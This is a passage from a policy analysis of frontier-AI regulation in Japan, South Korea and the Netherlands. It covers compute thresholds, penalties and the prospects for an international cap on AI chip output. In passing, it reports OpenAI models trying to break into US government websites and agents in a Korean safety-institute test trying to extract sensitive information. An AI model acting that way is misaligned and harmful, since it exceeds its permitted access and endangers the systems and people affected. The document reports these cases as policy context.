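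Domestic politics may have affected Takaichi's decision to attend. She had faced criticism for missing a video conference of G7 leaders on 2 October, Jiji Press reported, and Kihara said she joined the French meeting because it was important to explain Japan's thinking. Still, her warning was part of a wider government effort, since officials were already working on a law to deal with the same risk.

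### What the review has proposed

The working group first met on 28 October 2026. Three of its seven members had co-written a draft on AI governance in February 2024 for a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. That draft dealt with whether frontier models needed binding regulation. The government chose a softer law in 2025, so the review was at least as much a return to that question as a new inquiry.

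日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reported from the minutes that members had several complaints about Article 16. Article 16 covers harm that has already happened, and some members doubted that the government could use it to demand information about harm that was only likely. One member pointed out that laws for particular industries mostly cover the use of AI, so nobody regulates models during development and experiments. According to the group's later outline, some unnamed companies had refused to cooperate with government inquiries under the law.

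On 11 November, officials proposed binding rules only for AI systems that exceed a certain level of performance and pose a specified risk, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

The group heard from six companies the same day. Anthropic's subsidiary told it that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported legal duties for developers of the most advanced models, including a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. SB Intuitions, which develops AI in Japan, wanted the rules to apply equally to foreign providers, since the burden would otherwise fall on domestic companies.

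A week later, the group published an outline saying that regulating the development or use of AI itself was "not appropriate" and that the national policy of promoting research and competitiveness did not need to change. The group also rejected penalizing companies directly for what they do, or fail to do, when developing and using AI. The state would punish a company only for ignoring a government request or order.

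A government panel presented a fuller draft on 27 November, which Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) summarised from Japanese and other press reports. Providers of high-performance services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. They might also have to check the identity of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. The duty to report would extend to AI malfunctions, according to *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report from Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV.

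The government would enforce the safety duties in stages:

1. It would recommend a correction.
2. If the company ignored the recommendation without a good reason, the government would issue an order.
3. If the company disobeyed the order, it would face a penalty. Refusing a request for a report could also lead to one.

The draft does not include a figure for the maximum fine, but the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put it at 100 million yen, about $627,000. That would be less than the $1 million maximum in California's law and far below the EU's, which is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The drafters have not decided whether officials may inspect company premises. The AI Safety Institute might carry out technical investigations, which would make it part of a system with legal force for the first time.

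The draft would probably move Japan from the second step of the scale, voluntary testing and reporting, to the third, legal duties for developers. It suggests training compute as one possible way to decide which services count as high-performance, but does not set a threshold. The working group looked at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's of 10<sup>26</sup>. At the group's first meeting, one view was that the compute needed for a given ability would fall over time, so Japan would also need to test what models can do.

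Even a strict version would apply only to services with a significant number of users in Japan. A foreign company could train a dangerous model and use it only inside its own laboratories without coming under the law, although people could lose control of a model there too. And because the duties are for providers of AI services, the draft would impose none on the Japanese firms that sell wafers, coatings and machines to chip factories.

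The government plans to consult the public and submit a bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027, so the details could change considerably.

### What Japan's record predicts about a cap

Japan would probably resist a binding cap on chip output, which would go much further than any of the rules it has turned down. It built its international policy around a voluntary code and declined even a non-binding text because that text might tie it to one approach. Its working group has now rejected regulating AI development itself.

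Kihara's explanation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. He said Japan should not choose an approach yet, which leaves room for a stricter one later. He was also responding to a document that does not mention chips, so he had no reason to take a position on them. The working group's outline is stronger evidence because it records a considered view about where regulation should stop, although it too was about AI services, not hardware.

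Japan's response to Mythos gives more reason for hope. The government had preferred guidelines, but within eight months of the model's release it was drafting penalties. If ministers can change course that quickly after seeing what a model can do, a worse incident might persuade them to accept measures they would reject today.

However, the new duties would mostly affect foreign companies. The drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, and other press reports added Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Japan gives up little by regulating foreign developers, whereas a cap on AI chips would reduce sales at Tokyo Electron and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Its speed since April therefore shows that it takes the danger seriously, but is much weaker evidence that it would accept losses in its own industry. Japan's response to Mythos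 also gave it a reason to want more hardware, since AI developed in Japan needs computing power.

The plan to host a summit is also ambiguous. Takaichi ordered officials to work on it in December 2025, when the government was aiming for 2028, according to The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028* (2025). The newspaper reported that officials hoped to build an international network for trustworthy AI, but also to raise Japan's profile and attract AI companies, talent and investment. A government that wants to attract AI companies has little reason to make its summit about restricting their supply of chips. Still, a host can put a difficult subject on the agenda, and Japan got the G7 to agree on a code within months in 2023.

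Public spending is the strongest evidence that Japan is unwilling to limit AI chips. At the meeting where she ordered work on the summit, Takaichi also announced more than 1 trillion yen, roughly $6 billion, for AI-related measures. She said that "AI will dictate our national power" and called for a "counteroffensive" in AI, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. A year earlier, the previous government promised at least 10 trillion yen in public support for AI and semiconductors by the 2030 financial year. Japan has subsidised TSMC's factories in Kumamoto and is the main financial backer of Rapidus, a young company aiming to mass-produce advanced logic chips in Hokkaido from 2027.

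Rapidus would make the design of a cap especially important to Japan. If negotiators based each country's share on past production, Rapidus would add almost nothing to Japan's share because it had barely started, and Japan would stay dependent on Taiwan even while paying to reduce that dependence. The quota scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would be easier for Japan to accept, because Japan would divide its own allowance among manufacturers and could reserve part of it for Rapidus. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China set the ceiling, at least at first. Japan seems unlikely to let those two countries decide how many chips its factories may make, given that it would not let the Paris Call prejudge its approach to overseeing AI models.

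## South Korea: a compute threshold in law and a refusal to slow down

South Korea already has the kind of law that Japan is still drafting. Since January 2026, the law has imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, starting at a fixed amount of training compute. Yet the government refuses to slow AI down. It argues that South Korea is behind the United States and China, and that a leading country could withstand a pause but South Korea would fall further behind. It also says that work on safety must advance as fast as the technology.

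Ministers see no contradiction in this, because they never meant the law to slow AI development. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) quotes Kim Kyeong-man, the science ministry's head of AI policy, as saying, "The goal is not to stop AI development through regulation." He wanted people to trust AI enough to use it.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with support from both main parties, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It is mostly a law for promoting industry. Kim estimated that over 80 percent of its provisions do this, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported, for example by supporting research, training data and data centres. The rest regulates three areas:

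- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label realistic fakes clearly.
- Companies that use AI for important decisions in ten fields, including health care, hiring and lending, must manage the risks and keep people in charge. The law calls this "high-impact" AI.
- Companies with "high-performance" AI, meaning the most powerful models, must manage safety risks throughout a model's life.

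The compute threshold is part of the definition of a high-performance model. According to the science ministry, as ZDNet Korea reported the day before the law took effect, a model qualifies only if it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, uses the most advanced technology, and could seriously and widely affect people's basic rights. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide from the law firm DLA Piper, lists the same three conditions. So a model could pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and still be exempt from the duties on high-performance models, if officials decided that its potential effect on basic rights was not serious and widespread.

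Accounts differ on whether the threshold became law. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in a database of regulations, describes the signed decree as leaving out the safety provisions of earlier drafts. This is probably a mistake. On the day the president signed the decree, the ministry described the threshold as part of the new rules. A month earlier, the ministry had promised to finalise the decree largely as drafted and had rejected calls to suspend the duties, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

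In *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from November 2025, MSIT compared California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> with the EU's, which is ten times lower. The ministry chose the higher one, citing international trends and advances in the technology.

Under Article 32 of the Act, a company whose model meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks, run a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises the reporting deadlines proposed in a September 2025 draft notice. A company would report within three months of confirming that a model was covered, within a month of a major change or new risk, within seven days of a serious incident, and once a year after that.

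The Act also applies to systems built abroad if they affect users in South Korea, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and larger foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The Act does not cover AI used only for defence or national security.

### Light penalties and a year of grace

If a company breaks these rules, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, under a provision quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The government can fine the company only if it ignores the order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. The fine reported for Japan's planned law is about thirty times as large, but either amount would be negligible to a company that can afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

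The order could matter more than the fine, but it is aimed at correcting the violation. If a developer had no risk management plan, the minister could make it write one, and the developer could then continue with the same model.

For at least the first year, officials will investigate only in cases such as deaths or grave human rights abuses. The government may extend this grace period if international standards or market conditions change. Regular enforcement therefore cannot begin before late January 2027. The government is not known to have issued any orders or fines under the Act.

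Companies have mostly struggled with other parts of the law. By late September 2026, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews (2026). Companies had asked the ministry only about ten times to confirm whether a system was high-impact. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that officials were revising the guidelines on high-impact AI and hoped to finish in January 2027. In mid-November, ZDNet Korea was still reporting complaints that it was unclear who owed which duty, or who was liable when an AI agent caused an accident.

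Lawmakers have amended the Act once, and the changes have little to do with dangerous models. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim (2026), they encourage public bodies to adopt AI and help people who have trouble using it. The last changes took effect on 21 July 2026, and none is known to have altered the compute threshold.

Some members of the National Assembly want to go further and introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. All nine were pending in August, and neither of these two is known to have passed since.

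### Whom the threshold binds

In January 2026, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions for high-performance AI. Kim described the duty as preparation for much more powerful systems. The ministry is not known to have updated that assessment, although foreign developers have since released far more capable models.

South Korean developers, at least, are probably far below the compute threshold. The government is trying to change that through its sovereign model programme, which helps domestic companies build large models from scratch so that the country does not depend on foreign ones. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate some of them in later rounds.

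A simple formula shows roughly how much computation such a model needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters.

Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, said in September 2026 that no South Korean model had yet passed 1 trillion parameters, while the big American companies' models were thought to have more than 10 trillion, Segye Ilbo reported. A model with exactly 1 trillion parameters would therefore be at least as large as anything the sovereign programme had produced. If its developers trained it on 10 trillion tokens, a round number assumed here, it would take:

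6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is 60 percent of the threshold, and it is probably a large overestimate. Very large models usually use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that part. The table shows the result for a hypothetical model that uses a twentieth of its parameters.

| Hypothetical model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
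|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, all used | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 60% |
| 1 trillion parameters, a twentieth used | 50 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3% |
| 10 trillion parameters, a twentieth used | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 120% |

The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of computation. Still, a South Korean developer with the more realistic design would need over thirty times as much computation to reach the threshold. Independent estimates also suggest that the threshold is high. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places outside the United States and China that have no frontier developer. It identified frontier developers using outside estimates of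 training compute and the threshold in California's law, which is also 10<sup>26</sup>. Even the boundary cases, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, fell below it.

The threshold therefore mostly concerns American companies, and perhaps a few Chinese ones, but South Korean companies are not exempt. A domestic developer training a 1-trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. If the sovereign programme succeeds, the duties could apply to a national champion within a few years.

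### Arguments about using compute at all

Both supporters and opponents of regulation dislike the threshold. Before the law took effect, Lee (2025) reported in the business newspaper Hankyung that civil society critics complained it was "effectively unregulated", while companies said it would hurt their competitiveness. On the law's first day, unnamed people in the industry told ZDNet Korea that a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was not necessarily dangerous. The ministry replied that the figure was only one factor in judging a model.

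The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made the same objection in more detail in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It asked the government to drop compute as a criterion, because compute does not reliably predict risk, and instead have South Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after release and publish the results.

The objection is partly right, because a fixed compute threshold lets more dangerous models through as training becomes more efficient. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Tests need a model that already exists, and by then it may be too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Officials could sensibly use compute to choose which models to test, and then use the results to decide what to do about them.

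South Korea's Act requires developers of covered models to assess the risks themselves, but nobody outside the company currently has to test the models. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the governments they studied outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

### Why the threshold is not a ceiling on chips

Proposals for international agreements on AI use compute thresholds in two ways. *How to Catch a GPU* calls a threshold "strict" if training above it is illegal, and "regulated" if training above it requires a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals it compares give figures. Two of those would ban a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the other two would allow it only with a licence or under monitoring.

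South Korea's rule is milder than all four. Developers there need no permission to train a model of this size, and according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), covered systems "remain deployable when the applicable duties are met". The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at a threshold ten thousand times lower.

Even a strict compute threshold applies to individual models, whereas a cap on chip output would limit the world's supply of accelerators. By the MIRI draft's arithmetic, about 1,600 Nvidia H100 accelerators running for two years could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A company that did this might have to file a risk report with the South Korean government, though it would be using a tiny fraction of the world's chips. Another company could own a million accelerators, use them to train many smaller models or serve customers, and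 have no obligations under Article 32. The rule also places no duty on Samsung or SK Hynix as makers of HBM.

The threshold could still help a stricter regime a little, because it requires someone to measure compute. The ministry's draft guidelines allowed companies to calculate it from the model's design, estimate it statistically, or use hardware logs. International inspectors would need records like those logs. To enforce a cap on manufacturing, they would also need access to factories, which the Act does not give anyone.

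### South Korea as host and chair

South Korea has chaired three large international discussions of AI since 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol led the leaders' session with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Yoon said that governments had to balance AI's risks against its opportunities, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. His office counted it as an achievement that the summit had widened the agenda beyond safety to include innovation and inclusion. South Korea had thus begun the shift in emphasis away from danger that went much further at the Paris and New Delhi summits, although the ministers' text at Seoul still dealt with loss of control.

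The summit's one lasting result in South Korea was an AI Safety Institute. Yoon announced plans for it, and *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) linked his pledge to the new international network of such institutes. The institute opened later that year, and the Act now gives it a legal basis.

The institute has since worked with Singapore to test how safely AI agents handle tasks such as payments and writing, according to a column in Newspim (2026). It also built a social network for agents only and attacked five South Korean and foreign models there. The agents did not act together, but some tried to extract sensitive information. In June 2026, the institute agreed with OpenAI to share methods for evaluating high-risk abilities and to develop tests suited to the Korean language and society, Seoul Shinmun reported. It has a similar agreement with Canada.

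In September 2025, while South Korea held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council, President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's successor, chaired an open debate on AI and international peace and security. An open debate lets governments state their views but does not bind them, and this one led to no Council limits on AI.

A few weeks later, South Korea hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, where they adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 focused on innovation, skills and investment in AI infrastructure. APEC's members include the United States, China, Japan and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei). South Korea therefore got agreement from most of the governments that a chip cap would need, but on an initiative that would tend to increase demand for chips.

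South Korea has shown that it can bring rival governments together and is willing to talk about the dangers of AI. This record is much weaker evidence of what it would give up, because hosting brings prestige and none of the three meetings required South Korea to restrict its own companies. It also did not join the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

### The answer to calls for a slowdown

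Amodei's proposal on 12 September 2026 to pace AI development forced the government to state its position more clearly. Four days later, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also a deputy prime minister, replied on social media, "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*.

Bae gave two reasons. He thought adjusting the pace was a different matter for a leading country than for one that had to catch up and create new markets at the same time. He also expected the gap between countries with frontier models and those without to spread into industry, national security and future growth. Bae did not dismiss the danger, unlike President Trump, who that week had called concerns about AI safety "a hoax". He wanted the debate to be about responsibility rather than speed, and said that safety and trust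 had to keep up with the technology.

The presidential National AI Strategy Committee, which sets national AI policy, took the same position at a seminar on 1 October. Ha Jung-woo, its standing vice-chair, accepted that AI had become riskier but said South Korea had to find a way to become a leading power, ETNews reported. The committee proposed developing frontier models at home while speeding up work to check and control them. Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, went further, saying South Korea should first obtain technology that could improve itself and only then consider slowing down along with everyone else.

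This order of events is risky because self-improving AI is what Amodei and others fear people might lose control of. A country that waited until it had such a system would be slowing down at the most dangerous point. Kim worried that South Korea would become permanently dependent on foreign companies if it slowed down alone. That is a reasonable objection to acting alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that slowed the leaders too.

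At the seminar, Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the law's existing categories, high-impact AI and advanced AI defined mainly by compute, could not adequately manage the risks of frontier models, because the models were quickly becoming more general and less predictable, according to iNews24 (2026). He asked for new technical and legal responses. Unlike ITIF, which worried that the threshold would burden harmless models, he worried that it would miss dangers. He is not reported to have suggested a cap on chips, and his criticism doesn't imply one.

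### Would South Korea accept limits on its own industry?

South Korea deserves some credit for legislating. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the places they studied were in binding law. South Korea put a compute threshold into a statute while Japan was still relying on guidelines, and the ministry refused when companies asked it to suspend the duties. The rules on labelling and high-impact AI now apply to domestic firms, so the government is not regulating only foreign ones.

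On frontier models, however, the record fits a government that accepts rules as long as they place almost no burden on its own companies. Officials chose the higher of the two thresholds they compared, added two further conditions, and then assured companies that no existing model met them. If a South Korean developer approaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the government enforces the duties, the rule will look principled, even though it burdened almost no one at first. If the government instead raises the threshold or extends the grace period, the sceptics will have been right.

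A cap on chip output would be a much harder test because South Korea would lose both computing power and sales of HBM. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 (2026) aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and building an "AI highway" of computing infrastructure is the first of its twelve priorities. Investors seem to fear that a slowdown would hurt HBM sales. Two days after Amodei's essay, Samsung's shares fell 4.05 percent and SK Hynix's fell 6.35 percent, 민 (2026) reported in *AI 속도조절론 ‘세기의 논쟁’… 엔비디아 “가속” MS “통제”*.

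Bae's argument does not cover memory chips. He said that a country already ahead could adjust its pace, and South Korea is ahead in HBM. By his reasoning, it could show some restraint there, but nobody in the government is known to have drawn that conclusion. At the seminar, Ha spoke of securing an irreplaceable place in the global AI supply chain, which suggests he wants the world to depend more on South Korean hardware.

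There is some room for a bargain. South Korean developers might catch up if the leading ones slowed down, an employee of one AI company told iNews24. A cap that held back the largest American buyers and reserved some accelerators for smaller countries could therefore help the sovereign programme. In the same article, South Korean experts disagreed about how a slowdown would affect memory sales. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thought demand for HBM might fall, while Choi Byung-ho expected safety research to need even more hardware. But Choi was talking about slower development of models. If governments limited the number of accelerators directly, HBM makers would sell less memory for them, however useful the safety research was.

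The government is more likely to tighten its rules on models. Kim Sung-won's bill and Choi Dae-seon's criticism both point towards judging models by the threat they pose, and the AI Safety Institute already has some of the skills needed to do that. Ministers could tighten these rules without asking Samsung or SK Hynix to make fewer chips.

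## The Netherlands: a national position inside EU law

The Dutch government has signed more warnings about frontier AI than Japan or South Korea, but it also wants Europe to have more computing power. It is harder to establish what the government could do about chips, because the European Union makes many of the rules that a cap on chip output would involve.

### What the cabinet wants

The Dutch government set out its position most fully on 3 July 2026, in *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*. The strategy has three aims: to make Dutch and European companies more competitive, to depend less on foreign suppliers while keeping access to the most advanced models, and to ensure that people use AI responsibly and safely. The passage on risk is mostly about cyberattacks, disinformation, military uses and the power of a few technology companies. It mentions systems that make mistakes or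 behave unpredictably in only half a sentence.

In the strategy, the government says it is exploring, with like-minded countries, further international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure, "such as compute governance", to limit the risks of misuse and escalation. This is closer to the subject of chips than Tokyo or Seoul is known to have come. Compute governance can mean tracking chips, inspecting large data centres or making cloud companies check their customers, none of which reduces the number of chips that factories make. It could also include a production cap, but the government doesn't mention one. Elsewhere in the strategy, it wants Europe to build more AI infrastructure and increase its capacity to manufacture semiconductors.

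The government's wish for more capacity grew in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, told parliament on 31 August that the Dutch government had received no warning and that Europe had no models of comparable quality. The United States had lifted the restrictions by then, and she thought the immediate damage to Dutch business was small, but she still concluded that the Netherlands and Europe urgently needed more AI capacity of their own.

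The government has been less eager to pay for it. In March 2026 it said its budget had no room for Dutch participation in the EU's tender for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. When asked whether the June cut-off had changed this position, Aerdts replied that the government still preferred gigafactories financed entirely by the market.

The cabinet approved a broader vision for AI in November. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), the cabinet wants to give companies more room to develop and apply AI while setting limits to protect fundamental rights. A plan for the infrastructure and computing power the country needs is due in early 2027. The cabinet was still examining whether to set up a Dutch AI safety institute, which Prime Minister Rob Jetten had said in September he wanted.

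### What members of parliament have asked for

The House of Representatives helped bring about the international strategy. Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) wrote in their covering letter that the strategy carried out a motion introduced by MP Jesse Six Dijkstra and others in May 2024. The intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had already dealt with the motion's first request by analysing how AI strengthens threats to national security.

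Laurens Dassen, the leader of the small pro-European party Volt, made the demand closest to a slowdown. When he raised AI at the main budget debate in September 2026, the response was mostly jokes about Jetten's use of AI to write social media posts, according to ANP's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*. Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the Christian Democrats, took him more seriously, backing a safety institute and saying his party would support a full debate on AI if Dassen requested one.

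Jetten also welcomed the idea of an institute, preferably one set up with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. ANP's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* reported him as saying the Netherlands would meet like-minded countries, without the United States or China, around the UN General Assembly the following week to discuss much tighter AI rules. He then signed the call for control of frontier models at the assembly.

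After news that OpenAI's models had tried to break into American government websites, Dassen went further and asked for a "breathing space" for models that people no longer controlled (EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf*). He is not reported to have proposed a limit on hardware. It is unclear whether he put the request to a vote, or whether the House has ever voted on a pause, superintelligence or limits on compute. Without a vote, his remark shows only that one party leader wants a slowdown.

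In June, ministers had turned down a milder request from Volt for an emergency AI summit and a special council of ministers. They said these were unnecessary because existing bodies already discussed the subject, according to Eerste Kamer (2026), a record from the Dutch Senate. By September they were looking forward to a European Council devoted to AI, though mainly to discuss developing frontier models in Europe and securing access to them.

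### What The Hague can decide alone

Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes trade policy an exclusive competence of the EU, so a member state can legislate on it only with the EU's authorisation. Article 207 includes exports in trade policy. A government cannot avoid this by calling a measure security policy, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the Werner case of 1995 that a restriction on exports is still trade policy when its purpose is security.

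The EU gives its members some freedom to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use regulation lists goods that need an export licence, and national authorities decide on individual applications. Under Article 9, a government can also require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands did this in 2023 for some of ASML's machines.

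A cap would take the Netherlands well beyond that. No Dutch factory makes AI accelerators, so the Netherlands would contribute by limiting the machines that ASML builds, sells and services. The table separates the steps such a limit might involve from other ways of restricting compute. Its answers are partly judgement, since no court has ruled on a measure of this kind.

| Measure | Who could take it | Why |
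|---|---|---|
| Refuse a machine to a particular foreign buyer on security grounds | The Hague | National authorities decide on licences |
| Limit exports to every buyer, including allies | Mainly Brussels | This is general trade policy |
| Limit how many machines ASML builds in the Netherlands | Possibly The Hague, with a serious risk of losing in court | Production is not itself trade, but nearly all EUV machines leave the EU |
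| Ban commercial training runs above a certain size | Brussels | The AI Act sets common rules for models |
| Restrict new data centres | Mostly The Hague | Governments control land use and access to the grid |
| Join a treaty that caps chip output | Both, probably | It would cover trade and national security |

The second row matters most for a cap. Dutch officials might argue, with some plausibility, that losing control of AI would threaten public security. But the licensing rules are meant to control dangerous uses and unreliable buyers, and a cap would also have to apply to TSMC and SK Hynix, which are neither hostile nor suspect. Capping exports to the United States and Japan faces a further obstacle, because a general EU licence covers most listed goods going there and only the EU can change it.

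A limit on production may not avoid these rules. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported that ASML's EUV machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia. The European Commission could therefore treat a ceiling on building them as an export restriction, and ASML could challenge it too.

The EU has limited production before, through milk quotas that applied to Dutch dairy farmers from 1984 to 2015. Those quotas dealt with surpluses and prices, though, so they show only that the EU can administer a production limit once its members agree on one.

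The Dutch government has the most freedom over data centre construction. The Netherlands already bans hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, on new sites because land is scarce and the electricity grid is congested. The ban restricts where companies can put computing power, but it has little to do with AI risk, and companies can install the chips in another country instead. Aerdts told parliament that current policy leaves room for AI computing facilities that comply with the rules, and the government wants to remove obstacles to building them.

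### The AI Act's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Providers of all general-purpose models have light duties, such as documenting how they trained the models, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier ones. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

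In South Korea a model must also meet other conditions, but in the EU the duties apply to any model that passes the threshold unless the provider persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

The EU's threshold is also lower. About 1,900 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators could reach it in two months, and the hypothetical trillion-parameter model that fell below South Korea's threshold would be at six times the EU's.

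A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it, which can happen before training ends. It then has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
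- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a large provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. National regulators, including the Dutch ones, do not have these powers over general-purpose models.

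Withdrawal is a far stronger remedy than anything in South Korea's law or Japan's draft, and a company that expected it might hesitate to train a dangerous model. But it applies only to the European market, so a developer that lost that market could still sell everywhere else. Like Japan's draft, the Act would also largely not cover a foreign developer that kept a model inside its own laboratories.

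### What the Dutch vote for the Act reveals

The Netherlands supported the Act when EU governments adopted it in May 2024. The government says in its strategy that it pushed hard for a robust framework during the negotiations, and it has defended the result since. In a December 2025 letter in the papers of the House of Representatives, the cabinet endorsed a recommendation to keep existing EU rules, including the AI Act. Six months later, Aerdts said that dependence on American technology did not prevent the Netherlands or the EU from regulating AI (Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*).

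That consistency has some significance, because American companies that the Dutch rely on dislike the rules. But the threshold costs the Dutch economy very little. No Dutch developer is known to have trained a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the duties fall on companies in the United States and China and perhaps on Mistral AI in France. The closest Dutch interest is ASML's stake of about 11 percent in Mistral, which it bought for 1.7 billion euros, according to IO+.

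The vote also shows that the Dutch government is comfortable with constraints set by EU law. Such a law binds every European competitor equally, and the government counts the EU's 450 million consumers as leverage over foreign suppliers. The cost of a chip cap would fall on ASML, the Netherlands' most valuable company, whose customers are nearly all outside Europe. Dutch licensing of ASML's machines has cost the company sales, so it is a better test than the AI Act of whether the government would accept a cap.

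### The summits on military AI

The AI Act does not apply to military AI, an area where the Netherlands has tried to lead. In 2023 it started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and in 2024 it introduced the first UN resolution on the subject. It also took the chair of the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons for 2024 to 2026.

The Hague hosted the first REAIM summit in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. A similar number, without China, supported a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, which covered human control over nuclear weapons, among other things. In February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its text, and neither the United States nor China did. The Netherlands and South Korea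 signed all three texts, Japan signed at least the first two, and Taiwan signed none.

These texts are not binding, and they concern how armed forces use AI rather than how much computing power anyone has. But the Netherlands signed in A Coruña, in New York and at the November meeting in Paris, each time without waiting for the United States or China. The Dutch government seems more willing than South Korea's to go first, at least while doing so requires no sacrifice.

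### The Paris Call and the industrial coalition

On 2 December 2026, just over three weeks after the Netherlands signed the Paris Call, Jetten and President Emmanuel Macron presided over a summit in Paris on speeding up European AI. The eight companies behind it, which call themselves the Tech Creators Coalition, are ASML, Airbus, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens.

The two governments had already set out a shared position in September, when Macron visited ASML. Their joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Europe will bridge the tech gap* (2026), describes a chain in which frontier AI creates demand for compute, compute depends on semiconductors, and semiconductors depend on materials and equipment. The governments concluded that Europe "must remain indispensable" in that chain and wanted to "double down" on developing frontier models. A supporter of a cap would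 instead look for a point in the chain where limits could be applied.

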